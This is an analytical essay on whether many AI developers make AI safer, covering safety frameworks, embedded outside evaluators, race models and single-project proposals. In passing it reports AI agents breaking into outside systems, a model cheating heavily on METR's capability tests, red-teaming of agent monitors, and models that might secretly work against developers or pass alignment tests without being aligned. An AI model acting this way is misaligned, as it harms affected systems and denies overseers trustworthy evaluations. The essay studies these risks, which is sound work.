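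Livermore and Los Alamos both worked for the same government, and the University of California managed them both until 2006. Livermore is often cited as a case for variety, but the two laboratories differed in staff, habits and preferred designs, not in institutional form. A second independent team was enough to let them review each other's work.

Having the same owner probably helped, because the government could order each laboratory to share its secrets with the other and could fund both regardless of which had the better design. AI developers, by contrast, are competitors with trade secrets to protect, and antitrust law may make some of them wary of working together.

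Separate owners can check each other when they have enough to lose. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect reactors and share good practice. Hausman explains that they had realised an accident at any plant could lead to the closure of all of them. AI developers may face the same threat, since a disaster at one could turn the public and governments against the rest. But the electricity companies of 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so they could help a neighbour run its reactors more safely without losing customers.

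## Do safety practices tried at one developer spread to the others?

Before a safety practice can spread from one AI developer to another, the second developer has to find out about it, judge that it works and accept its drawbacks. But the first developer may keep its results secret, or the results may be hard to interpret. Even a competitor that understands them may decide that the practice would slow it down too much.

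The losses at each step multiply. In the earlier example, a tenth developer had to lower the risk at each of the other nine by about a ninth to offset the risk it added. If each of the nine had an even chance of getting through each of the three steps, only about one in eight would adopt the newcomer's method. The method would then have to remove almost nine-tenths of the risk at those developers to offset the added risk.

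Developers can also copy one another too quickly. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the organisation theorist James March argued that organisations tend to explore new methods too little, because exploiting known ones pays off sooner and more reliably. He simulated an organisation of 50 people with beliefs about 30 features of the world. The organisation's official view shifted towards the beliefs of members who were right more often than it was, while all members gradually adopted the official view. The organisation ended up knowing more when its members learned slowly, because fast learners gave up their unusual beliefs, including correct ones, before anyone else could benefit from them.

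March's simulation kept score of who was right. AI developers have no such score for the most serious risks, so they may copy a company because it is successful or admired, even if its safety methods don't work.

### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels of danger, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities got ahead of its safeguards. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Both used the same basic design but different names for the levels.

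The shared design and staggered dates suggest that companies copied each other. However, METR, then named ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea and published its own guide to such policies the same month Anthropic published its policy. Some companies may have learned more from METR than from each other.

Governments played a larger part in the next wave of frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 all published theirs that month. The shared deadline explains the timing better than Anthropic's influence does, but it does not by itself explain why the frameworks looked so similar.

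Publishing a safety framework was common by the end of 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who review the science of AI safety for governments, count 12 companies that published or updated one that year. Companies with mission guardians, parts of large listed groups, start-ups and a company with close ties to its government all had frameworks, so institutional form was not a major barrier to adopting them.

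Two sets of laws then made the practice harder to avoid. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The EU's code of practice also asks for a framework, and EU officials gained the power to enforce the underlying rules in August 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that frameworks became fuller as these deadlines approached. But companies have been less ready to adopt the parts that would constrain them than to publish a framework. The institute found that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

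### Retreats spread too

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise to pause, the most demanding part of its original policy, in the policy's third version. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It added that tests for dangerous capabilities had been less conclusive than it had hoped, and that governments had been slow to act. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was ahead of other developers and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

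OpenAI had made a similar change ten months earlier, when it reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. By summer 2026, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They urged Anthropic to reverse its change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI.

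Anthropic's argument has some merit, but the company already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, which is also when rivals are likely to be close behind. If having rivals is a good enough reason to withdraw the promise, it could never have had much effect.

A retreat from a precaution also gets through the three steps more easily than the precaution itself. Anyone can read a company's new policy, nobody needs to run an experiment to see that it saves money, and rivals can copy it at no cost. This fits the earlier suggestion that cheap practices would spread between forms of developer while expensive ones stayed where they began, except that here even the developer that began the expensive practice dropped it.

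According to the Future of Life Institute, in the first half of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause in AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. All three made their support conditional on well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that others could verify.

Yet Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after a series of incidents with AI agents that summer, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. A company can therefore slow down without a binding promise, but it can also speed up again when it chooses.

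### Outside evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models, and the developer controlled what they published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company reviewed and approved its assessors' publications. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. OpenAI did not use that right, but METR warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

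Anthropic had similar powers. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the company could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. On 12 September Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the participating organisations.

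The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest published terms.

| Evaluator | Team | Access | What the developer can remove from the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Company laptops, offices and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Information in narrow categories set in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved employees | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
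| Transluce at OpenAI | A team for six weeks | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic's terms are more generous. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the company gave up its veto, encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, and lets METR say publicly whether a redaction was justified. At OpenAI, Apollo's team must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

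Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

One advantage of OpenAI's programme is that its assessors have different specialities. Apollo looks for models that secretly work against their developers, while Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it trains. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo's team may publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, and can take disputes directly to that committee. An ordinary company could send such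 a report to its directors, but few of them would have a duty to put the mission first. This arrangement is one of the clearer ways in which an unusual institutional form has improved a safety practice.

### Copying or a common cause?

OpenAI seems to have copied Anthropic's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's. The two pledges came less than two weeks apart and used the same unusual phrase, "employee-like access".

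It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would have brought in evaluators anyway. Both companies' agents had broken into outside systems that summer, so both needed to reassure the public. On 29 September both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its four agreements as part of its commitments under the accord and, according to Mowshowitz, did not mention Altman's earlier promise.

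Evaluators were also pressing for the change. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

The best evidence that one company copied another is a shared detail that nothing outside the two companies required. OpenAI copied the phrase from Anthropic, but not the broad access to staff, the internal tools or the narrow categories of redaction. If Google and Meta now bring in evaluators too, that will be weak evidence that they learned from Anthropic, because they signed the same accord and their own models had also broken into outside systems.

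METR has carried some practices from one company to another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models. A METR employee also spent three weeks in 2026 attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI later had METR test its monitoring in a similar way. An evaluator that works for several developers can apply what it learned at one to the next without publishing anyone's secrets. But if all of them rely on the same evaluator, they may all miss the problems it misses.

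Some critics, such as Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, think METR is the wrong organisation for the job because it has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Yet its first major report from inside Anthropic, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was fairly critical. The evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Social ties may still soften a report in ways that outsiders cannot see.

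### What stops developers from learning

Even a willing evaluator cannot pass on everything it learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Other developers could therefore read those conclusions but not study most of the reasons for them. Anthropic said it wanted to keep back information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is partly commercial and partly about safety, because details of how AI speeds up research could help a careless company move faster.

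Antitrust law may deter more direct cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several things developers could do together, such as testing each other's models, reporting accidents to one another and sharing computing power for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have agreed to share safety information with each other, but few details are public.

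A joint pause is probably the hardest case legally, because competitors who agree to hold back their products are restricting output. American regulators issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in 2024. That year, Anthropic asked for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead thinks even a mistaken fear of prosecution can prevent useful work, and suggests that legislators create exemptions like the existing ones for some joint research.

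Worry about competition law explains only part of the developers' silence. No competition law prevents a company from publishing a test it has invented or an honest account of an accident. Companies often have commercial reasons to stay quiet, and an exemption from competition law would not remove those reasons.

The lack of measured results may be the biggest obstacle to the spread of safety practices. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate the length, in hours of human work, of software tasks the model could complete half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR left out those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

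Measuring whether a model might resist human control is harder still. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for it and that developers rarely make claims precise enough to disprove. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass the test. Cotra therefore worries that talk of audits is premature, and wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can first work out a good standard. Publishing that evidence would conflict directly with Anthropic's reason for redacting.

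### Do common rules set a floor or make everyone alike?

Governments can spread a practice faster than imitation does by requiring it of every developer. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Since the six include companies with and without guardians, the accord should narrow the differences in practice between institutional forms, at least in America.

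Common rules improve safety most at the companies that would otherwise do the least about it. For example, a requirement to hire an auditor changes little at a developer that already has one, but it could change a lot at SpaceX, whose AI unit has a failing grade for safety.

Developers could all adopt the same inadequate method. If a law in 2024 had required them to test each model just before release and nothing else, every company could have complied and still missed the problems that led to the break-ins of 2026. Uniformity required by law is worse than uniformity that comes from ordinary imitation, because a company that wants to try something better must still pay for the required method.

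The EU's code partly avoids this problem by letting companies set their own danger levels and decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies can also comply with the law without signing the code, and Meta refused to sign it. This flexibility preserves variety, but it also lets a company set itself a lenient limit.

California's law could discourage firm promises, including promises to pause, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework and risks more fines if it promises more. Nobody has shown that this influenced Anthropic's decision in February 2026, and the company's stated reasons concern competitors. A regulator could reduce the problem by setting minimum requirements that apply regardless of what a company promises.

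March's simulation suggests standardising practices that are already well understood and protecting experiments where knowledge is lacking. Reporting accidents and letting outside evaluators publish unfavourable findings are probably understood well enough to standardise. Methods for detecting deception in a model still need experiments, since nobody has a reliable one yet.

### Competing auditors and private regulators

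Some proposals rely on variety among auditors instead of variety among developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors with deep access examine whole companies as well as individual models. They describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if governments adopted the plan.

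Competition between auditors is useful only if developers can't choose the most lenient. Suppose each of three auditors has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. If the developer can approach all three and publish only the most favourable result, the chance of approval is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. If all three have to approve, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent. But if each auditor also has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, requiring all three approvals would block 27 per cent of safe models.

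Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts to prevent this shopping around, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, like the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Keeping auditors independent is already a practical problem. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Fees can also compromise an auditor, though less obviously, which may be why Transluce accepts none from OpenAI for its pilot.

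Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government license several private regulators. A developer could choose one and submit to its rules. In return, courts would not hold the developer liable when customers misused its models. The regulators would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, so different approaches could run side by side. A regulator could also pass safety information between developers that fear sharing it directly would break antitrust law.

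The scheme would deliberately create variety, but developers would choose their regulator, so a strict one might attract no clients. Ball includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, and the government could withdraw a lax regulator's licence. But officials would have to recognise that a regulator was lax before a disaster exposed it. The liability protection would also remove one of the developers' reasons to be careful.

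Officials could test regulators and auditors, much as airport authorities send fake weapons through security to see whether screeners notice. For example, they could have researchers train a model with a hidden fault and see which auditors find it. This would give developers some of the measured results they now lack, although auditors who are good at finding planted faults may still miss kinds that the researchers didn't anticipate.

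## Does a larger number of developers make a dangerous race more likely?

Auditors and regulators have a harder job if competition pushes developers to cut corners. In most economic models of AI development, adding developers increases that pressure. Even if nobody is racing, each extra developer could also have an accident or make a reckless decision. But having more developers also gives society more chances to discover a good safety method and leaves less power with any one organisation.

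### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

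Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At zero enmity a team doesn't mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is large, a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

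In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. Its AI also becomes more likely to fail, but that matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

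If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. When there are five teams, each is less likely to win, so its own lack of precautions is less likely to matter, but it gains as much advantage from skipping precautions as it would with two.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when enmity is 0.5.

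| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Five teams are safer than two in only one row of the table, where each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. When every team's capability is public, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead over the runner-up, and that lead is usually smaller when there are more teams. AI developers are probably closest to the public case because they publish test scores for their models, although they can hide how good their unreleased models are.

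Less enmity always makes the race safer in this model, and a developer's institutional form could affect its enmity. A nonprofit might be content to see a careful rival succeed, whereas investors in a start-up could lose everything if a rival won. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study a promise by companies to share extreme profits, which might lower enmity if the losers benefited too. But Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so their results cannot show what happens when one friendly team joins several hostile ones. The friendly team would presumably take more precautions and so win less often.

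Their model also leaves out accidents at teams that lose the race. If it counted them, a larger number of teams would look worse.

### What later models change

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts it towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives. When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, all of them race, even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Consolidation can reduce the risk in some circumstances, but so can the entry of a cautious public developer. Adding such a developer could therefore make AGI less dangerous even where competition is the main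 cause of the danger.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for a similar race. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI models more capable, and a catastrophe at any developer ruins them all. With two developers, each devotes 11 per cent and the risk of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With three, each devotes 50 per cent and the risk is 75 per cent. With four or five, each devotes 95 per cent, the most Gan's model allows, and the risk is 81 per cent.

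To explain the pattern, Gan calculates how much danger a month's delay must remove before a developer will accept it. With N developers, the minimum is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. The first term grows with N because each developer considers only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. The second grows because each developer has more rivals to take the prize from. The minimum reduction is about 5 per cent a month with two developers, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. A reduction of 0.25 per cent would be enough if a common rule bound all the developers.

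These figures assume that each developer creates less danger as the number of developers grows, so that the total danger at any given pace stays the same. When Gan instead assumes that the danger from each developer at a given pace doesn't shrink, developers may slow down when there are many of them, because the prize is a smaller part of what they stand to gain. Total risk still rises with each developer added, from one up to five.

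Gan's results describe a mechanism and do not measure the actual danger. The 75 per cent risk in the main version of the model comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that three developers would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore assumes a fast race and cannot show that one is happening. A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points in the main version, but by 21 points in a version where the race carries a 25 per cent risk.

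In this model, if one of three developers slowed to the pace that would be best for them all, its rivals would cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what a rule binding all three would achieve. A company whose mission guardian insisted on restraint would therefore do some good even if no other company copied it, but much less than a law would.

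Developers might also restrain each other without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the companies' capabilities are equal and only a little ahead of safety research, both pause until the research catches up. If their capabilities are too far ahead, both race. According to Gan's summary, a permanent race is possible when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high.

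Hidden capabilities make this kind of restraint harder, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is safest. The results differ because the teams in their model choose a level of safety once, while these companies can respond when they notice a rival speeding up. Real developers make many decisions over several years, so openness probably helps them more than ignorance would. But watching one another gets harder as the number of developers grows.

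Similar technology could also make a race worse. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are closely correlated. They also describe the opposite problem, in which companies wait too long because they would rather learn from a rival's trial. More varied technologies might therefore restrain a race even if the number of developers stayed the same.

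Evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants responded to what their opponent had just done and were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. Risk tolerance alone did not explain their choices. If AI companies behave the same way, more developers would make a race more dangerous, because only one can lead and the rest are behind. But the participants did not have to answer to regulators, customers or safety staff, and a company that has fallen far behind may leave the race for a different market.

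A developer can catch up by skipping precautions only if precautions take time. *To regulate or not* (2019) builds this assumption into its model, which divides a race into steps. Safe developers spend resources on precautions at every step and move at normal speed, while unsafe developers skip the precautions and move faster. In a race of 30 steps, an unsafe developer that was 1.5 times as fast would finish after 20 rounds, with its safe rival still ten steps behind. Precautions that don't slow a developer down, such as a better filter for training data, would weaken the incentive to skip them, however many developers took part.

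### When the least cautious developer decides

A larger number of developers can be dangerous even when they all have good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone but must each judge whether an action is wise. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, thought a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

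The probability that at least one of N people wrongly acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

where p is the chance that any one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one. Suppose that the action's true value is −1, and that people's estimates of it vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 1. Then p is 16 per cent. The chance that somebody acts is 40 per cent with three people, about 50 with four and 79 with nine.

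Publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model fits this description well, because nobody can recall them. Even if eight of nine developers decided against it, the ninth could still publish. A developer also profits from a popular release, so its estimate of the release's value is likely to be too favourable to begin with.

Variety of opinion makes the unilateralist's curse worse. If all nine developers made the same error, the chance of a harmful release would stay at 16 per cent. If their errors were independent, and differences in ownership and outlook raised the standard deviation of their estimates from 1 to 1.5, the chance would be 93 per cent. The independence that helps a group of developers find new safety methods also makes it more likely that one of them will do something the others consider reckless.

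Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people could share their evidence before anyone acts, hold a vote, or demand a higher expected benefit when many others could also act. In 1974 American biologists agreed to pause certain recombinant DNA experiments until they could discuss the dangers together, and they kept to the agreement until they met the following year. A law can serve the same purpose within one country, but the most permissive country may then decide for the rest.

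The curse can also work in reverse, with one developer blocking a good plan that needs everyone's consent. If nine developers had to agree to a worthwhile pause, and each had a 16 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one refused would again be 79 per cent. The leading American developers have supported a pause only if others stop too, and that condition is harder to meet when there are more developers.

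The main objection is that people who defied their peers have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret American papers about the Vietnam War, though most officials with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak. They reply that people may remember the successes and forget the failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone more generally. The objection seems right about warnings, since one developer that reveals a danger its rivals would rather hide can help everybody. It is much less convincing about releasing a dangerous model, because the harm could be large and irreversible.

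### A worked example

To compare the benefit of more searches for a safety method with the harm from more accidents, suppose that each developer has a 20 per cent chance of finding a good safety method and a 5 per cent chance of a grave accident, all independent. Suppose also that a developer that finds the method shares it with everyone before any accident happens.

| | One developer | Three | Nine |
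|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody finds the method | 20% | 49% | 87% |
| Chance of an accident if nobody finds it | 5% | 14% | 37% |
| Total risk if the method cuts each developer's risk to 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Total risk if the method cuts each developer's risk to zero | 4% | 7% | 5% |

With nine developers and a method that leaves each with a 1 per cent risk, there is an 87 per cent chance that they all use the method, and the chance of at least one accident is then 8.6 per cent. There is a 13 per cent chance that nobody finds the method, and the chance of an accident is then 37 per cent. The overall chance is about 12 per cent, which is higher than with three developers. Nine developers are safer than three only if the method is extremely good, leaving each developer with a risk below about 0.4 per cent.

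A single developer is safer than either group, even with a perfect method. In that case the total risk rises from 4 per cent with one developer to a peak of 7.6 per cent with four, and falls below 4 per cent only at 11 developers. A single developer formed by merging three might do better. If it kept their combined 49 per cent chance of finding the method but had only one developer's chance of an accident, the total risk would be 2.6 per cent.

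The total risk depends heavily on whether developers share safety methods. If a perfect method protected only the developers that found it themselves, the risk would be 12 per cent with three developers and 31 per cent with nine. These figures may be more realistic than those in the table, since developers have been slow to adopt each other's costlier precautions.

Correlation can help or harm, depending on what the developers have in common. If they face the same dangers, so that either all of them have an accident or none does, but their ideas are independent, the total risk with a perfect method is 2.6 per cent with three developers and 0.7 per cent with nine. If they all have the same ideas but their accidents are independent, the total risk becomes 11 per cent with three and 30 per cent with nine. A larger number is therefore most useful when developers face a common problem and think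 about it differently. The current situation is uncomfortably close to the second case, because many of today's founders trained at the same few companies, while a faulty test environment or a careless release can happen at any company separately.

Racing would quite easily remove the advantage of having nine developers rather than three. With a perfect method, the advantage would disappear if the extra competition raised each developer's chance of an accident from 5 to 8.4 per cent, or lowered its chance of finding the method from 20 to 16.5 per cent.

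### One model, one set of faults

If one developer supplied everybody, a fault in its model would appear everywhere at once, as the cracks did in France's standardized reactors. The example omits this risk because it treats a sole developer's mistakes as no worse than any other developer's.

A shared system can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two employers who in turn hire one person each from the same pool of applicants. Each can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

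Suppose the algorithm ranks Ann first and Carl second, while one employer's evaluator prefers Beth. If both employers use the algorithm, they hire Ann and Carl. If that employer relies on its evaluator instead, they hire Ann and Beth. Beth may well be better than Carl, because the evaluator's first choice comes from a new judgement, while the algorithm's second choice repeats any mistakes in its original ranking.

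Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two employers can each choose the same algorithm, whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people if neither used it. Such an algorithm, more accurate than the evaluators it replaces, always exists if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking must be better, on average, than the second choice in that ranking. Second, the employer that hires second must do better when the first employer used a less accurate ranking.

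The result applies only loosely to AI safety, because two developers can both use the best safety method, while two employers cannot hire the same person. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also found that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it studied, although it did not settle the question for other models.

The value of an independent judgement does carry over, even if that judgement is less accurate. If two independent teams each use a test that misses 20 per cent of dangerous faults, and either can stop a release, only 4 per cent get past both, fewer than with a single test that misses 10 per cent. Both teams could have the same owner, like the two American weapons laboratories, provided managers did not overrule them.

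### Should there be a single project?

Some researchers want to end the race by combining the leading developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for a partnership between the American government, its allies and the main Western AI companies. Belfield compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which America leads and allies share the cost in return for access. That programme is also notorious for delays and overspending. The partnership would start with a pilot, then buy a larger share of the most advanced chips for each new generation of models. Companies could keep building smaller models or adapting the partnership's, but the partnership might eventually carry out all of the largest training runs.

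Belfield compares this allied partnership with private companies and a purely national project. In Belfield's judgement, the partnership ranks first for safety, legitimacy, peacefulness, avoiding a hostile race and avoiding misuse, second for security, behind a national project, and last for feasibility. The argument for safety is that a project with a clear lead has time to test its models properly, and that allies and companies would want to see evidence before a dangerous step. But Belfield expects the American government to make the final decisions, so the allies' main power would be to complain or leave.

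Belfield admits that going from about four projects to one would concentrate power and could impose a "one-size-fits-all approach" to training, but replies that rising costs are already limiting the frontier to a few very large companies. Since Belfield wrote, Anthropic and OpenAI have raised enormous sums and new companies have raised billions, so costs have not yet reduced the field to one or two developers.

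By contrast, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that centralising Western development would probably do more harm than good, but stresses that this is very uncertain. A single project would reduce racing among Western companies. But regulation could also reduce it somewhat, and competitors have reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research.

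The effect on rivalry with China is harder to predict. Combining Western computing power might extend America's lead and give it time to be careful. It could also prompt China to combine its own developers, try harder to steal the models or blockade Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. If politicians had justified the combined project as a way to beat China, it might be difficult to slow down even with a comfortable lead. Belfield's case depends on a clear lead, but Chinese models are now only about six months behind.

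A Western merger would also leave at least two competitors. In Gan's illustration, going from three developers to two lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent, while a common rule for all three lowers it to 6 per cent. If those proportions are roughly right, an agreement on pace would reduce the risk far more than a merger, though it would be harder to enforce across borders.

A single project could be more or less secure than several. It would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would be a more attractive target. It might also employ so many people in so many buildings that it would be no easier to protect than several smaller projects.

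Forethought worries mainly about how much power a project with no Western competitor would have. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing, such as a model secretly trained to be loyal to one leader. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would fall further behind. It would also work very closely with the government, which could make a coup or a permanent dictatorship easier. Written limits might help, but a powerful enough project could ignore them, whereas a company that ignores its competitors loses business.

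How someone weighs these dangers depends largely on how likely they think an AI takeover is. Suppose a single project would cut that risk by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of a takeover is 10 per cent, the project increases the overall danger, because it removes only two points of takeover risk. At 40 per cent it removes eight points, which outweighs the three it adds. Forethought puts the risk from misaligned AI (systems with aims their developers did not intend) below 10 per cent, so people who are more worried about it could accept most of Forethought's analysis and still want a single project.

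Forethought also doubts that centralisation is inevitable. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to develop, two projects could share the revenue and both make a profit. A government could stop the leader from pulling too far ahead of its rivals by making it sell them models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best one. That would preserve competition, but it could also make the race tighter.

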